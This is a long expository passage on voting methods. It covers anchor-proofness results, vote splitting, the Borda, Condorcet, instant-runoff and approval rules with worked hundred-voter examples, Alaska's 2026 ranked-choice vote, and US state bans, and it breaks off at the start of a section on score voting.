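Fioravanti and Terzopoulou call a rule anchor-proof if the order of presentation never affects the result, whatever the voters' preferences. They prove that for approval ballots the only anchor-proof rules are constant, meaning that the result is the same whatever the ballots say. The proof starts from the fact that under any other rule, there is some profile in which one voter could change the result by handing in a different ballot. We can choose the voter's two ballots so that they share a candidate. (If they don't, consider a third ballot approving everyone on either one. It must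 give a different result from at least one of the first two, and it overlaps with both.)

Suppose the shared candidate is this voter's favourite, and everyone on either ballot is acceptable. An organiser can get the voter to fill in one of the ballots by presenting the candidates on it from worst to best, then everyone else. The voter approves nobody after meeting the favourite. The organiser can produce the other ballot in the same way, so the order alone changes the result.

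In *Anchor-proofness in Voting with Ranked Ballots* (2026), the same two researchers let voters rank the candidates they would have approved. The favourite now comes top of the ballot whatever order the voter meets the candidates in, but the rest of the ballot can change. A voter who meets the candidates from best to worst writes down only the favourite. Any ranking could therefore shrink to its first name under a different order, and an anchor-proof rule has to give the same result for both ballots. So a rule for ranked ballots is anchor-proof if and only if it uses first places alone.

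For example, suppose the voters in the first electorate find all three candidates acceptable. If they meet the candidates from worst to best, they rank all three, and instant-runoff voting elects C. If they meet them from best to worst, they each write only one name. Instant-runoff voting then eliminates B, whose ballots have no second choice, and A beats C by 40 to 35. Plurality elects A in both cases.

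A bad rule can be anchor-proof too, such as one that elects the candidate with the fewest first places. But plurality is the only anchor-proof rule that meets Goodin and List's conditions when we apply them to first places.

First places are immune in the model because its voters always recognise their favourite, but real voters may be less reliable. Political scientists have found that the order of names on the ballot can affect votes in elections where each voter marks one name. The model's voters also can't go back to earlier options. That might be realistic for an online platform that shows projects one by one, but not for a paper ballot that shows all the names together. There is good evidence that people judge by contrast. Fioravanti and Terzopoulou cite research by Radbruch and Schiprowski, who found that evaluators rated a candidate lower when the other candidates they had seen were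 better. But this effect is much weaker than the one in the model, where voters refuse to approve anyone worse than the best so far.

The theorems also describe the worst case, in which each voter can have a different order and a rule fails if even one result changes, so many elections may be safe. Under approval voting, a candidate wins in every order if more voters rank that candidate first than find any single rival acceptable. An organiser who knows nothing about voters' preferences can't safely manipulate approval voting through the order, though in some cases knowing only the candidates' first-choice totals is enough. Randomising the order could reduce the bias on average. The results seem to be a better argument for designing online ballots carefully than for giving up second choices.

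### Vote splitting and spoilers

Critics of single marks object mainly to vote splitting. In the first electorate, 60 voters rank A last, but A wins because they divide their marks between B and C. If either B or C had not stood, the other would have beaten A by 60 to 40. B and C are therefore both spoilers, losing candidates whose removal would change the winner. A second round helps, because C then beats A, but it doesn't eliminate spoilers. Without A in the race, B would have beaten C by 65 to 35, so A is now a spoiler. *Conquering the Multiverse* (2025) reports that none of the 22 voting experts surveyed in 2010 approved of plurality.

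French runoffs provide direct evidence of how much vote splitting matters. *Expressive Voting and Its Cost* (Pons and Tricaud, 2018) compares parliamentary and local elections in which the third-placed candidate just reached the 12.5% needed for the second round with those in which the candidate just missed it. According to *Expressive voting and its consequences*, a note on this research by the French policy institute IPP, a third candidate raised turnout by 7.8 percentage points and cut the top two candidates' share by 6.9 points. In 19.2% of elections, the third candidate's presence caused the top-two candidate ideologically closer to them to lose.

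Defenders reply that parties and voters can adapt. Similar parties can agree on a joint candidate, as IPP recommends, and some voters desert a favourite who has no chance of winning. Goodin and List point to California's 2003 recall election, in which five of the 135 candidates for governor received 98% of the votes. The French evidence suggests that this adaptation is far from complete, since third-placed candidates generally stayed in the race and many of their supporters still voted for them.

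Ranked ballots don't eliminate spoilers either. In Alaska's 2022 special election for the US House, Peltola won under instant-runoff voting, but *A Mathematical Analysis of the 2022 Alaska Special Election for US House* (2022) shows that Begich would have won if Palin had not run. Such cases are rare, though. *An Evaluation of Borda Count Variations Using Ranked Choice Voting Data* (2025) found a spoiler rate of 1.6% for instant-runoff voting in 396 elections with ten or fewer candidates.

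Delemazure (2026), in *Independence of Approximate Clones*, compared plurality and instant-runoff voting using the same complete rankings from 1,070 Scottish local elections. Removing a losing candidate could change the winner in 32% of the elections under plurality, but in only 7% under instant-runoff voting. The plurality figure is probably too high for real single-mark elections, because the Scottish elections filled several seats and parties often ran more than one candidate. With one seat to win and one mark per voter, a party would have good reason to run just one.

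## The case for ranking the candidates

On a ranked ballot, a vote can still count after the voter's favourite has lost. In the first electorate of the hundred-voter example, rankings would show officials that the 60 voters who marked either B or C all prefer both candidates to A.

Voters can also rank candidates just by choosing between pairs. Someone who writes A, B, C would choose A over B, A over C, and B over C if only the two candidates in each pair were standing. A ranking of ten candidates contains 45 such choices, none of which requires a scale. The choices do have to be consistent. With three candidates there are eight possible sets of choices, but only six form a ranking. The other two are cycles, such as A over B, B over C and C over A.

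### Borda's points

Borda presented the problem of vote splitting to the French Academy of Sciences in 1770, using an example with 21 voters. One ranks the candidates A, B, C, seven rank them A, C, B, seven rank them B, C, A, and six rank them C, B, A. If each voter votes only for their first choice, A wins with 8 votes, against 7 for B and 6 for C, although 13 voters put A last. Borda compared B and C to two athletes who exhaust each other and then lose to a weaker third.

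Borda's solution was to give points for each position. With 2 points for a first place and 1 for a second, C wins his example with 26 points, ahead of B with 21 and A with 16. The next table applies the same points to the first electorate.

| Voters | Ranking | Points for A | Points for B | Points for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | A, B, C | 80 | 40 | 0 |
| 35 | C, B, A | 0 | 35 | 70 |
| 25 | B, C, A | 0 | 50 | 25 |
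| Total | | 80 | 125 | 95 |

B wins, mostly because 75 voters ranked B second. Voters only rank the candidates, and the counting rule sets the points for each rank. Borda argued that a voter who writes A, B, C gives us no reason to place B closer to A than to C, so officials should treat the two steps as equal. That is a guess about how far apart the voter would place the candidates, and it can be a poor one. In the second electorate, A's supporters would have scored B at 1 out of 10, but the Borda count still places B halfway between A and C.

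### Condorcet's pairs

Condorcet, whose *Essay* on majority decisions appeared in 1785, wanted officials to compare the candidates two at a time. This method elects B in the first electorate, because B beats A by 60 to 40 and C by 65 to 35.

Part of Condorcet's argument was that a majority is more likely than any one voter to judge a pair of candidates correctly. This holds if each voter is more likely than not to be right and voters judge independently.

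The two methods agree on the first electorate, but Condorcet found an example with 81 voters where they don't.

| Ranking | Voters |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | 30 |
| A, C, B | 1 |
| B, A, C | 29 |
| B, C, A | 10 |
| C, A, B | 10 |
| C, B, A | 1 |

A beats B by 41 to 40 and C by 60 to 21, but B wins the Borda count with 109 points to A's 101. A and B have 11 third places each, but B has 39 firsts and 31 seconds while A has 31 firsts and 39 seconds, so B wins under any scheme that gives more points for a first place than for a second. Condorcet complained that opinions about C, who has no chance, decide the result between A and B.

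Donald Saari, a mathematician who defends the Borda count, thinks the head-to-head results are the misleading ones here. He would set aside ten voters with each of the rankings A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Those 30 voters put every candidate first, second and third equally often, so he regards them as a tie. For the same reason, he would set aside one voter with each of the other three rankings. Of the 48 voters who remain, 28 rank the candidates B, A, C and 20 rank them A, B, C, so B wins both head-to-head and under the Borda count.

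The disagreement is about whether the 30 voters cancel out. The positions they give the candidates do, but 20 of them prefer A to B and only 10 prefer B to A. Someone who thinks a contest between A and B should depend only on how voters compare the two has no reason to ignore these 30 voters.

### Majority cycles

Saari's 30 voters are an example of a majority cycle, which Condorcet discovered. The smallest version needs only three voters.

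| Voter | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

In an election with three voters, voter 1 ranks the candidates A, B, C; voter 2 ranks them B, C, A; and voter 3 ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three voters prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Each voter's ranking is consistent, but the majority preferences form a cycle. Whoever wins, two of the three voters prefer the same other candidate. The example is symmetrical, so any rule that treats all voters alike and all candidates alike must produce a three-way tie.

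A larger cycle need not end in a tie. Suppose C's 35 supporters in the first electorate put A second instead of B. Then A beats B by 75 to 25, B beats C by 65 to 35, and C beats A by 60 to 40. Minimax elects A, whose worst defeat is the smallest. Ranked pairs also elects A. Officials accept the head-to-head results from the largest majority to the smallest, skipping any that would complete a cycle, so they accept A over B and B over C but skip C over A. The 60 voters who prefer C to A may not find this convincing, and instant-runoff voting would elect C.

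Cycles are a serious problem for the theory because they mean that "what the majority wants" may not exist. They seem to be rare in political elections, as Ding and colleagues' figures suggest, but one arose among the three leading candidates for a Minneapolis city council seat in 2021.

### Hare's transfers

Borda's and Condorcet's methods had little influence on public elections. The method that spread came from Thomas Hare, an English barrister who published his plan in the late 1850s. Carl Andræ had independently introduced a similar system in Denmark shortly before. John Stuart Mill became Hare's best-known supporter.

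Hare wanted as many voters as possible to help elect a member of parliament. His plan developed into the single transferable vote, which treats a ranking as instructions for transferring the vote. A candidate who reaches a quota of votes wins a seat, and officials transfer any votes above the quota to those voters' next choices. If seats remain, they eliminate the last-placed candidate and transfer those votes too. In modern versions with S seats, the usual quota is the smallest whole number above 1/(S + 1) of the votes. With two seats and a hundred voters, the quota is 34, so A and C would both win seats in the first electorate.

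In the early 1870s William Ware, an American architect, applied the same idea to a single seat, which gives instant-runoff voting. In the first electorate, B drops out and B's 25 votes pass to C, who beats A by 60 to 40.

The Borda count and Condorcet's comparisons elect B from these same ballots because they use different parts of the rankings than instant-runoff voting does. A's and C's supporters all put B second, but instant-runoff voting would count those second choices only after A or C was eliminated, and B is eliminated first. The Borda count includes every second place from the start. In a head-to-head comparison with C, B gets the full support of A's voters because they rank B above C, even though they put B second.

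Supporters of instant-runoff voting see an advantage in ignoring a voter's second choice until the favourite is eliminated, because the second choice then can't hurt the favourite. They also doubt that a candidate with only 25 first choices has enough committed support to govern. Supporters of Condorcet methods reply that 65 voters would rather have B than C, yet instant-runoff voting elects C. The two sides disagree about what kind of support a winner ought to have, and the ballots can't settle that.

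### Doing without a common unit

Economists later gave a different argument for using only rankings. Many nineteenth-century economists treated utility as a quantity they could add up across people. By the 1930s, economists had shown that consumers' rankings of goods were enough to explain what they buy. A shopper with utilities of 10, 7 and 0 for three goods makes the same choice among them as one with 100, 99 and 0, because both rank the goods in the same order.

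Lionel Robbins, a British economist, argued in 1932 that no observation could show that one person's satisfaction was greater than another's. In a 1938 article he retold a story about a high-caste Brahmin who claimed to be ten times as capable of happiness as an untouchable. Robbins had no sympathy for the Brahmin, but could think of no scientific test that would refute the claim. He was willing to treat people as equally capable of satisfaction, but regarded this as an ethical assumption rather than a finding of economics.

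Kenneth Arrow brought this view into the theory of voting in *Social Choice and Individual Values* (1951), which starts from the position that "interpersonal comparison of utilities has no meaning". Arrow therefore considered only voting rules that use rankings alone, and proved that none of them can meet a short list of reasonable conditions when there are three or more candidates.

The second electorate shows why a common unit matters. C has the highest total score there, with 575 points to A's 400. Suppose that A's 40 supporters feel everything twice as strongly as other people, so that their scores of 10, 1 and 0 should be 20, 2 and 0. A then has 800 points and wins. Officials who add up scores must either make such a correction or assume that it isn't appropriate. Counting rankings avoids this decision, because doubling a voter's scores doesn't change the order of the candidates.

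### Slight and strong preferences

Critics object that a ranking records a near-tie and a large gap in the same way. The first and second electorates have identical rankings, so officials have to elect the same candidate in both. If they elect B, who has the highest total score in the first electorate, they also elect B in the second, where B has the lowest. Electing C has the opposite problem.

Ordinalists, who think a voting rule should use only rankings, reply that majority voting already ignores strength of feeling. In a referendum, a lukewarm yes cancels out a passionate no, and most people think of this as equality. Counting intensity would give more power to people who feel strongly or say they do.

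Some also reply that rankings contain indirect evidence of intensity. A voter who puts eight candidates between A and B probably cares more about which of the two wins than a voter who ranks them next to each other. But these positions depend on who else is standing. Suppose C's party nominates a second candidate, D, in the first electorate, and everyone ranks D immediately below C. Under the Borda count, with 3 points for a first place, C now has 195 points and B has 190, so C wins instead of B even though nobody has changed their mind about B or C.

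The argument from equality is stronger, but if a 10 does mean roughly the same to everyone, a ranked ballot will still sometimes elect a candidate who is much worse for voters overall than another. Ordinalists accept this because they doubt that anyone can compare one voter's gains and losses with another's, or think an election shouldn't depend on that comparison.

### Incomplete and tied rankings

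So far every voter has ranked every candidate. If some don't, the effect depends on the rule. Suppose A's 40 supporters in the first electorate keep the same preferences but write only a 1 beside A. Instant-runoff voting still elects C, because officials never reach those voters' second choices. Under the Borda count, if officials split the leftover point on each of these ballots equally between B and C, C wins with 115 points to B's 105 and A's 80. In the head-to-head comparison, the 40 ballots no longer rank B above C, so C beats B by 35 to 25.

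Some countries avoid the problem by requiring complete rankings. Voters for Australia's House of Representatives must number every candidate. Alaska lets voters stop whenever they like, and the Alaska Division of Elections' *Election Results* (2026) page explains how the state counts irregular ballots. If a voter skips one rank, officials move on to the next, but if a voter skips two in a row, no later rankings count. If a voter gives two candidates the same rank, that rank and all lower ones are void.

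Alaska chose its rule about equal ranks, and ranked ballots can work without it. If a voter ranks two candidates equally, officials can count the ballot for neither of them in a head-to-head comparison. In an instant-runoff count, they could give each candidate half a vote. Alaska's rule is simpler, but it discards information that the voter reported.

### Where voters rank candidates

Ranked ballots have a long history in national elections. Australia adopted instant-runoff voting for its House of Representatives in 1918, soon after a Labor candidate won a by-election with about a third of the vote because two rivals on the right split the rest. Malta has used the single transferable vote since 1921 and Ireland since 1922. Irish governments held referendums in 1959 and 1968 on replacing it with plurality, and voters rejected the change both times.

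A ranked ballot doesn't guarantee a proportional result. In Malta's 1981 election, the Nationalist Party won a majority of first choices but a minority of seats, because of how the votes were distributed across districts. Malta later amended its constitution to prevent this from happening again.

The other ways of counting rankings are much rarer in public elections. Nauru elects its parliament with a variant of the Borda count, in which a first place is worth 1 point, a second 1/2 and a third 1/3. Condorcet methods are mostly confined to private organisations, such as the Debian software project.

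In the United States, about two dozen cities adopted the single transferable vote before 1940, but most later abandoned it. Reformers now mainly promote instant-runoff voting, which Americans usually call ranked-choice voting. Alaska, Hawaii and Maine use it for at least some statewide elections, and municipalities in 14 states use it locally, according to Ballotpedia's *Ohio becomes second state this year to ban ranked-choice voting* (2026). FairVote, which campaigns for ranked ballots, listed two states, ten cities and two counties that would use them in November 2026 (Oberstaedt and Huang, *Where will ranked choice voting be used in the 2026 elections?*, 2026).

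More states have banned ranked-choice voting than use it. Six passed bans in 2024 and six more in 2025. Indiana followed in February 2026, and Ohio became the nineteenth in March. *Map shows where each state stands on ranked choice voting* (Skinner, 2026) still listed 19 in late October. Ballotpedia found that Republicans controlled both the legislature and the governorship in 17 of these states when the bans passed. Kansas and Kentucky had Republican legislatures and Democratic governors.

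Ohio's ban on ranked-choice voting exempts cities that have a constitutional right to choose their own voting system. But the Ohio Revised Code section *Ranked choice voting prohibited* (2026) also makes any city or county that approves ranked-choice voting ineligible for payments from the state's local government fund. Sharon Ray, a Republican legislator, argued that the software updates for ranked-choice voting would be expensive and that counties with older voting machines would probably have to replace them. Mia Lewis of Common Cause Ohio, which opposed the bill, asked why the state should discourage local governments from trying a system that might suit them better.

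Vice President JD Vance made a more basic objection in October 2026, saying that "the person who wins the most votes should win". Instant-runoff voting meets this standard if "votes" means votes in the final round. Vance seems to have meant first choices, and by that measure A should win in the first electorate, although 60 of the 100 voters prefer C to A. Vance also called the system confusing, but whether it is depends on how real voters cope with it.

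### Alaska's vote in November 2026

Alaska's voters adopted their system in 2020 and first used it in 2022. Each voter picks one candidate in an open primary, the top four advance whatever their party, and voters rank them in the general election. An attempt to repeal the system in 2024 failed by 743 votes. A second attempt, Ballot Measure 2, failed by a wider margin on November 3, 2026. The unofficial count of November 13 showed 53.52% for keeping the system and 46.48% for repeal (Percival, 2026, *Alaska voters reject ranked-choice repeal after chaotic election*).

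The result is only partial evidence of support for ranking, because the measure would also have brought back party primaries and repealed rules on disclosing the sources of campaign money, and some voters may have opposed it for those reasons. Supporters of the current system say it gives voters more choice and has produced a more moderate legislature, according to the Daily Sitka Sentinel's *Alaska voters reject ballot measure seeking to repeal open primaries* (2026). Opponents, including President Trump, say it confuses voters.

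The campaign coincided with a dispute over the US Senate race, in which the ballot listed both the Republican senator, Dan S. Sullivan, and a retired teacher named Daniel J. Sullivan Jr. Election officials had tried to keep the teacher off the primary ballot, but a state judge overruled them and Alaska's Supreme Court upheld the decision. The teacher then finished in the top four.

Republicans alleged that the teacher was running to confuse voters. The New York Times reported that operatives aligned with the Democratic candidate, Mary Peltola, had helped recruit candidates who would weaken the senator. Peltola denied knowing about this, and the teacher denied that his candidacy was illegitimate. The US Justice Department sued the state over the possible confusion and tried to block certification of the result, but dropped that attempt after the election.

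A ranked ballot gives some protection against such confusion. If a voter ranked the teacher first by mistake and the senator second, the vote would go to the senator once the teacher was eliminated. On a single-mark ballot, the senator would lose that vote. But this helps only voters who ranked the senator too, and officials can't assume that everyone who chose one Sullivan wanted the other. Alaska's open primary may have made the problem more likely, since two candidates from the same party can both reach the general election.

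Officials didn't need second choices to decide the race. Peltola won 144,486 first choices, or 50.1%, and the senator won 131,965, according to Gooding (2026), in *Mary Peltola's Alaska senate election result Is certified*. The teacher won 4,765. If all those votes had gone to the senator, Peltola would still have won by 7,756.

Rankings were counted in a state legislative race, where Doug Massie beat Kevin McCabe, a fellow Republican, by three votes after the transfers. McCabe requested a recount. The Daily Sitka Sentinel's *Alaska Division of Elections certifies 2026 election results* (2026) reported that Senator Sullivan conceded on November 24, the day after the state certified the results. State and federal criminal investigations into the alleged recruitment of candidates were still under way.

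## The case for approving any number of candidates

On an approval ballot, voters can support several candidates without ranking them. In Alaska's Senate race, for example, a voter who wasn't sure which Sullivan was the senator could have marked both. The candidate with the most marks wins.

Robert Weber, who apparently coined the term "approval voting", thought of the method after two elections in New York State. In 1970 James Buckley, a Conservative, won a US Senate seat with 39% of the vote, while two more liberal candidates, Richard Ottinger and Charles Goodell, got 37% and 24%. The next year a Democrat became mayor of Ithaca with 29.1%, while three Republicans, two of them running as independents, split 60.7%. In *Approval Voting*, Weber (1995) recalls backing losing candidates in both elections.

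Several other researchers had the same idea independently in the 1970s. In 1978 Brams and Fishburn set out a formal theory of the method in an article also called *Approval Voting*, and used the Senate race to illustrate it. They cite an estimate that Goodell, who came last, would have won under approval voting with about 59%, against about 55% for each of the others. The estimate is plausible for a candidate in B's position in the hundred-voter example, but it depends on a guess about how many names voters would have marked.

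### Easy to fill in, easy to add up

Voters who want to mark only one name can still do so, and a second mark doesn't weaken the first. Approving B leaves A's total unchanged, whereas under cumulative voting a point given to B is one that A doesn't get. Supporters of a minor candidate can therefore mark a stronger one too, and their support still counts in the minor candidate's total.

But the extra mark can make A lose to B. FairVote (2011) calls approval voting "unworkable in contested elections" because voters who understand how to vote strategically have an advantage over those who don't.

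Approval voting adds up the votes for each candidate, as plurality does. Weber noted that most voting machines could already handle approval ballots. In races for several seats, officials set a limit on the number of marks the machine accepts. For approval voting, they would set it to the number of candidates.

Brams and Fishburn (2003), in *Going from Theory to Practice*, add that approval voting should raise turnout and reduce negative campaigning, since candidates would want approval from their rivals' supporters. These predictions about behaviour are much harder to establish than the simplicity of the count.

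### Approval in the hundred-voter example

Suppose all voters approve of every candidate they score at 5 or more.

| Electorate | Approvals for A | Approvals for B | Approvals for C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 40 | 100 | 35 | B |
| Second | 40 | 25 | 60 | C |

In both electorates, the winner is also the candidate with the highest total score. No rule that uses only rankings could elect the highest-scoring candidate in both. The approval ballots differ because A's and C's supporters find B acceptable only in the first electorate, and B's supporters find C acceptable only in the second. Voters can therefore convey something about strength of preference just by marking names.

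But the ballot has no instruction to set the approval cutoff at 5. The next table uses the first electorate's scores and changes only which voters approve of a second choice.

| Voters who also approve of their second choice | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 40 | 25 | 35 | A |
| A's and C's supporters | 40 | 100 | 35 | B |
| B's supporters | 40 | 25 | 60 | C |

All these ballots are sincere in Brams and Fishburn's sense, because nobody approves of a candidate while leaving out one they like better. Yet the three candidates can finish in any order. If w of A's and C's supporters also approve of B, and z of B's supporters also approve of C, the totals are 40 for A, 25 + w for B and 35 + z for C, where w can range from 0 to 75 and z from 0 to 25. With w = 12 and z = 0, for instance, the order is A, B, C.

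Brams and Sanver (2005), in *Critical Strategies Under Approval Voting*, worked out which candidates can win in this way when voters have strict rankings. Candidate X does best against every rival if the voters who rank X last mark only their favourite, and everyone else marks X and every candidate they prefer to X. On these ballots, a rival Y gains on X only from voters who put Y first and X last, while X gains on Y from everyone who prefers X to Y. X therefore cannot win if, for some rival Y, more voters put Y first and X last than prefer X to Y. In the first electorate, 35 voters put C first and A last, but 40 prefer A to C, so A can win despite losing to both rivals head to head.

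### Indeterminate or responsive?

Saari and Van Newenhizen (1988), in *The problem of indeterminacy in approval, multiple, and truncated voting systems*, consider this a serious flaw. They call a system completely indeterminate if, for some set of voters' rankings, the voters' choice among sincere ballots can produce every strict finishing order. They prove that approval voting is completely indeterminate with three or more candidates.

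Their proof starts with equal numbers of voters holding each possible ranking. If every voter marks the same number of names, all the candidates tie. Small changes in how many names particular voters mark can then put the candidates in any order. This also happens if the numbers holding each ranking are slightly unequal, so the examples aren't isolated cases. It can also happen when there is a Condorcet winner, as in the first electorate.

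The theorem also covers cumulative voting and score voting, as well as the Borda count if voters can leave candidates unranked. Among rules that give fixed points for each position, only plurality is exempt when voters can stop ranking early. However, the theorem doesn't establish how likely each result is. It allows every combination of sincere ballots, including ones voters might hardly ever produce.

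In *The responsiveness of approval voting*, Brams, Fishburn and Merrill (1988) replied that approval voting's indeterminacy is a virtue, because voters' strength of feeling can influence which sincere ballot they choose and they have less reason to misrepresent their preferences. Brams and Sanver later argued more explicitly that the result should depend on which candidates voters find acceptable. Rankings don't show this, since a voter who can accept only a first choice may rank the candidates in the same order as one who can accept everyone but the last. Brams and Sanver would put voters' judgments of who is acceptable even ahead of electing the Condorcet winner.

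The two sides disagree about what a voter's opinion includes. If it is only a ranking, approval voting can produce different winners from the same opinions. If it also includes a line between acceptable and unacceptable candidates, the different winners come from electorates with different opinions. On the second view, Saari and Van Newenhizen's result is unsurprising, because it restates the fact that rankings alone don't give officials enough information to run approval voting.

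The defence works best if voters sort candidates into two groups and like all the candidates within each group equally. Each voter then has only one sensible ballot, and Brams and Fishburn prove that the approval winner then beats or ties every other candidate head to head. This is because voters who approve of both a and b, or of neither, are indifferent between them, so the difference in approvals equals the difference in head-to-head votes.

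Saari and Van Newenhizen call this assumption "critical and controversial", and the hundred voters don't satisfy it. A's supporters in the first electorate give B a 7, clearly worse than a 10 and clearly better than a 0. They could reasonably approve of B or not, and their choice might depend on who else is standing, the polls or even, as the anchoring theorems suggest, the order in which they consider the candidates. So the indeterminacy remains a problem for voters without a definite line, even if we know their exact scores.

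Officials can't work out from a voter's scores where that voter draws the line between approved and unapproved candidates, which affects how approval ballots should be classified. Sanver (2009), in *Approval as an Intrinsic Part of Preference*, treats the line as part of the voter's preferences, so it adds information that the scores don't contain. If voters instead draw the line to suit each election, it is safer to treat the marks as nominal.

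### Votes for and against

Brams came to approval voting through negative voting, in which each voter casts one vote either for or against a candidate. With three candidates the two systems are equivalent, because a vote against C has the same effect on the margins as approving A and B. With four candidates, approval voting also lets a voter support two against the other two, which negative voting does not. In the late 1980s, some voters in the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe crossed off the candidates they opposed. This is logically the same as approving the rest, though Brams and Fishburn think it almost surely feels different.

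A three-way ballot lets voters be for (+1), neutral about (0) or against (−1) each candidate. Suppose voters are for anyone they score at 8 or more and against anyone they score at 3 or less. In the first electorate, B wins with +25, ahead of A with −20 and C with −30. In the second, C wins with +20, ahead of A with −20 and B with −50. A's supporters in the first electorate, who score B at 7, can be neutral about B instead of having to decide whether a 7 is good enough for approval.

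But voters must now choose two thresholds instead of one, so the problem of where to set them remains. Adding 1 to each value turns the ballot into a score ballot from 0 to 2, so it is cardinal.

How blanks are counted matters more here than on an approval ballot, where a blank has the same effect as a rejection. If a blank counts as neutral, an unknown fourth candidate whom everyone leaves blank would score 0 in the first electorate and finish ahead of both A and C. The UN Security Council has used a similar ballot in straw polls for Secretary-General, with the options "encourage", "discourage" and "no opinion". A permanent member can veto a candidate, so the Council doesn't simply add up the answers.

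### Electing several people

Approval ballots can also fill several seats, but the result then depends heavily on the counting rule. Suppose 54 voters approve of A, B and C, 46 approve of D and E, and there are three seats. The simplest rule elects the three candidates with the most approvals, who are A, B and C. Proportional approval voting, described earlier, counts a voter's second successful candidate as half the value of the first and the third as a third, so it elects two of A, B and C and one of D and E.

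Brams and Kilgour propose another rule in *Satisfaction Approval Voting*. A voter's satisfaction with a committee is the fraction of the voter's approved candidates who are on it, and the committee with the highest total satisfaction is elected. The table compares three committees.

| Committee | Total approvals | Proportional approval score | Satisfaction score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 162 | 99 | 54 |
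| A, B, D | 154 | 127 | 59 |
| A, D, E | 146 | 123 | 64 |

Each rule picks a different committee from the same ballots. Counting total approvals gives the larger group all three seats. The proportional rule elects A, B and D, with a score of 54 × 1.5 + 46 = 127. This gives the larger group two seats and the smaller group one, the closest match to their sizes. The satisfaction rule gives the smaller group two seats because each of its voters marked only two names, so each name receives half a vote instead of a third.

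The argument that a second mark doesn't weaken the first therefore applies only to the simplest of the three rules. Under proportional approval voting, once a candidate a voter approved has won a seat, that voter's other approvals count for less in filling the remaining seats.

Proportional approval voting is also harder to count. Aziz, Gaspers and colleagues proved that finding the winning committee is NP-hard, which means no known method is fast in every large election. With 20 candidates and 10 seats, there are 184,756 possible committees. Officials can avoid the search by filling one seat at a time and reducing the weight of ballots that have already helped elect someone. In the example, A, B and C tie for the first seat with 54 each, and A wins the tie-break. The larger group's ballots then count half, so D wins the second seat by 46 to 27. B takes the third by 27 to 23. The full search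 gives the same committee here, but the two methods don't always agree.

### Professional societies

The Mathematical Association of America first used approval voting in 1987, and several other societies adopted it around the same time. The American Mathematical Society adopted it for some offices in 1992, partly because counting single transferable votes by hand had become too much work.

The Institute of Management Sciences first tested approval voting in its 1985 elections, when it sent members an unofficial approval ballot along with the official single-mark ballot. Of those who voted, 85% returned the approval ballot. In one three-candidate contest, candidate C won the official vote by 8 votes, but candidate B would have won under approval voting by an estimated 170. In a head-to-head vote, B and C would have tied at an estimated 914 votes each. B received more approvals because more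 of the third candidate's supporters approved of B (36%) than of C (23%), and because C's supporters were more willing to approve of B than B's supporters were to approve of C.

Critics worry that approval voting rewards bland candidates whom few people object to. Brams and Fishburn looked for this in 16 elections at four societies. In 12 of them, the winner led both among voters who marked few names and among those who marked many. In the other four, the winner did better among those who marked few, the opposite of what critics would expect. These results are reassuring, but society campaigns are usually polite, and a polarised public election might turn out differently.

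The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, with about 377,000 members, had a more heated debate. In 1986 Irwin Feerst, a candidate from outside the leadership, won 35% of the vote and came within 242 votes of becoming president-elect, because two official nominees split most of the rest. The board adopted approval voting the next year, and Feerst accused it of trying to undermine his candidacy. He came last of four in 1988. Of the 5,985 members who approved of exactly three candidates that year, 5,605 left out the same one, a vocal critic of the leadership, and so in effect voted against him.

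The institute dropped approval voting in 2002. Its executive director said that "few of our members were using it". In the Mathematical Association's 1987 election, too, 79% of voters marked only one name. If nearly everyone marks one name, approval voting will usually elect the plurality winner, though those who mark more can still decide a close race.

### Fargo and St. Louis

Fargo, North Dakota, adopted approval voting by ballot initiative in 2018 for electing its mayor and four commissioners. Candidates had been winning commission seats with small shares of the vote in crowded races. The city used the system in three elections, and winners' support rose from about 17% in 2018 to about 45% in 2024 (Gall, 2025, *Fargo's odd voting system banned by North Dakota Legislature*). That comparison overstates the reform's effect, because shares tend to rise when voters can mark more names, even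 if nobody's opinion changes.

In 1987, North Dakota's Senate passed a bill to introduce approval voting in some statewide elections, but the House did not. The North Dakota Legislative Assembly's *House Bill No. 1297* (2025) bans approval voting and ranked-choice voting in elections and nominations for local, state and federal office, and voids any conflicting local ordinance. It passed by 75 votes to 16 in the House and 38 to 8 in the Senate. Governor Kelly Armstrong signed it on April 16, 2025, according to Reform Fargo, the campaign for approval voting in Fargo. The previous governor had vetoed a similar ban in 2023, according to American Experiment's *North Dakota set to ban ranked-choice and approval voting*.

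Supporters of the ban wanted the whole state to use the same voting method, while opponents argued that cities should decide for themselves. Secretary of State Michael Howe backed the ban but testified that approval voting had caused no problems in Fargo, the Kiowa County Press reported. The ban was in force when Fargo elected its next mayor in June 2026.

The bill defines each system by its counting rule as well as its ballot. It defines approval voting, for example, as a system in which voters may mark everyone they approve of and the candidates with the most votes win. Read literally, this definition wouldn't cover proportional approval voting, which uses the same ballot.

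St. Louis, Missouri, whose voters adopted approval voting in November 2020, uses it only to choose finalists. Voters approve any number of candidates in a nonpartisan primary, and the top two advance to a final in which each voter marks one name. In the first such primary for mayor, in March 2021, Tishaura Jones received approval from 57% of voters and Cara Spencer from 46%. Jones won the final by about 52% to 48%. In 2025 Spencer led Jones in the primary by 68% to 33% and won the final with 64%.

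The final reduces the threshold problem but doesn't solve it. In the first electorate of the hundred-voter example, A can no longer win, wherever voters draw their lines, because A would lose a final against either B or C. But the winner still depends on those lines. If everyone approves only of a favourite, A and C advance and C wins. If everyone draws the line at 5, B and A advance and B wins.

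In November 2024, Missouri voters approved a constitutional amendment that bans ranked-choice voting and limits each voter to as many votes for an office as there are seats. The amendment exempts existing city systems like the one in St. Louis.

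## The case for numerical scores and verbal grades

On a rated ballot, A's supporters in the first electorate can give B a 7 instead of deciding whether to approve of B. Some rated ballots use numbers and others use words such as Good or Poor. People who favour these ballots disagree about what the ratings mean. Some would add up the scores and elect the candidate with the highest total. Others think that adding grades makes no sense, and would elect the candidate with the highest median grade, which is the middle one when a candidate's grades are in order.

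With only two grades, adding scores and comparing medians both elect the candidate with the most approvals. With three or more, the two methods can elect different candidates. Hillinger (2005), in *The Case for Utilitarian Voting*, treats approval voting as the simplest way of adding scores, while Balinski and Laraki (2007), in *A theory of measuring, electing, and ranking*, treat it as a special case of their median method.

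### Adding up the scores

If s_ij is the score that voter i gives candidate j, then candidate j's total among n voters is

T_j = s_1j + s_2j + ... + s_nj,

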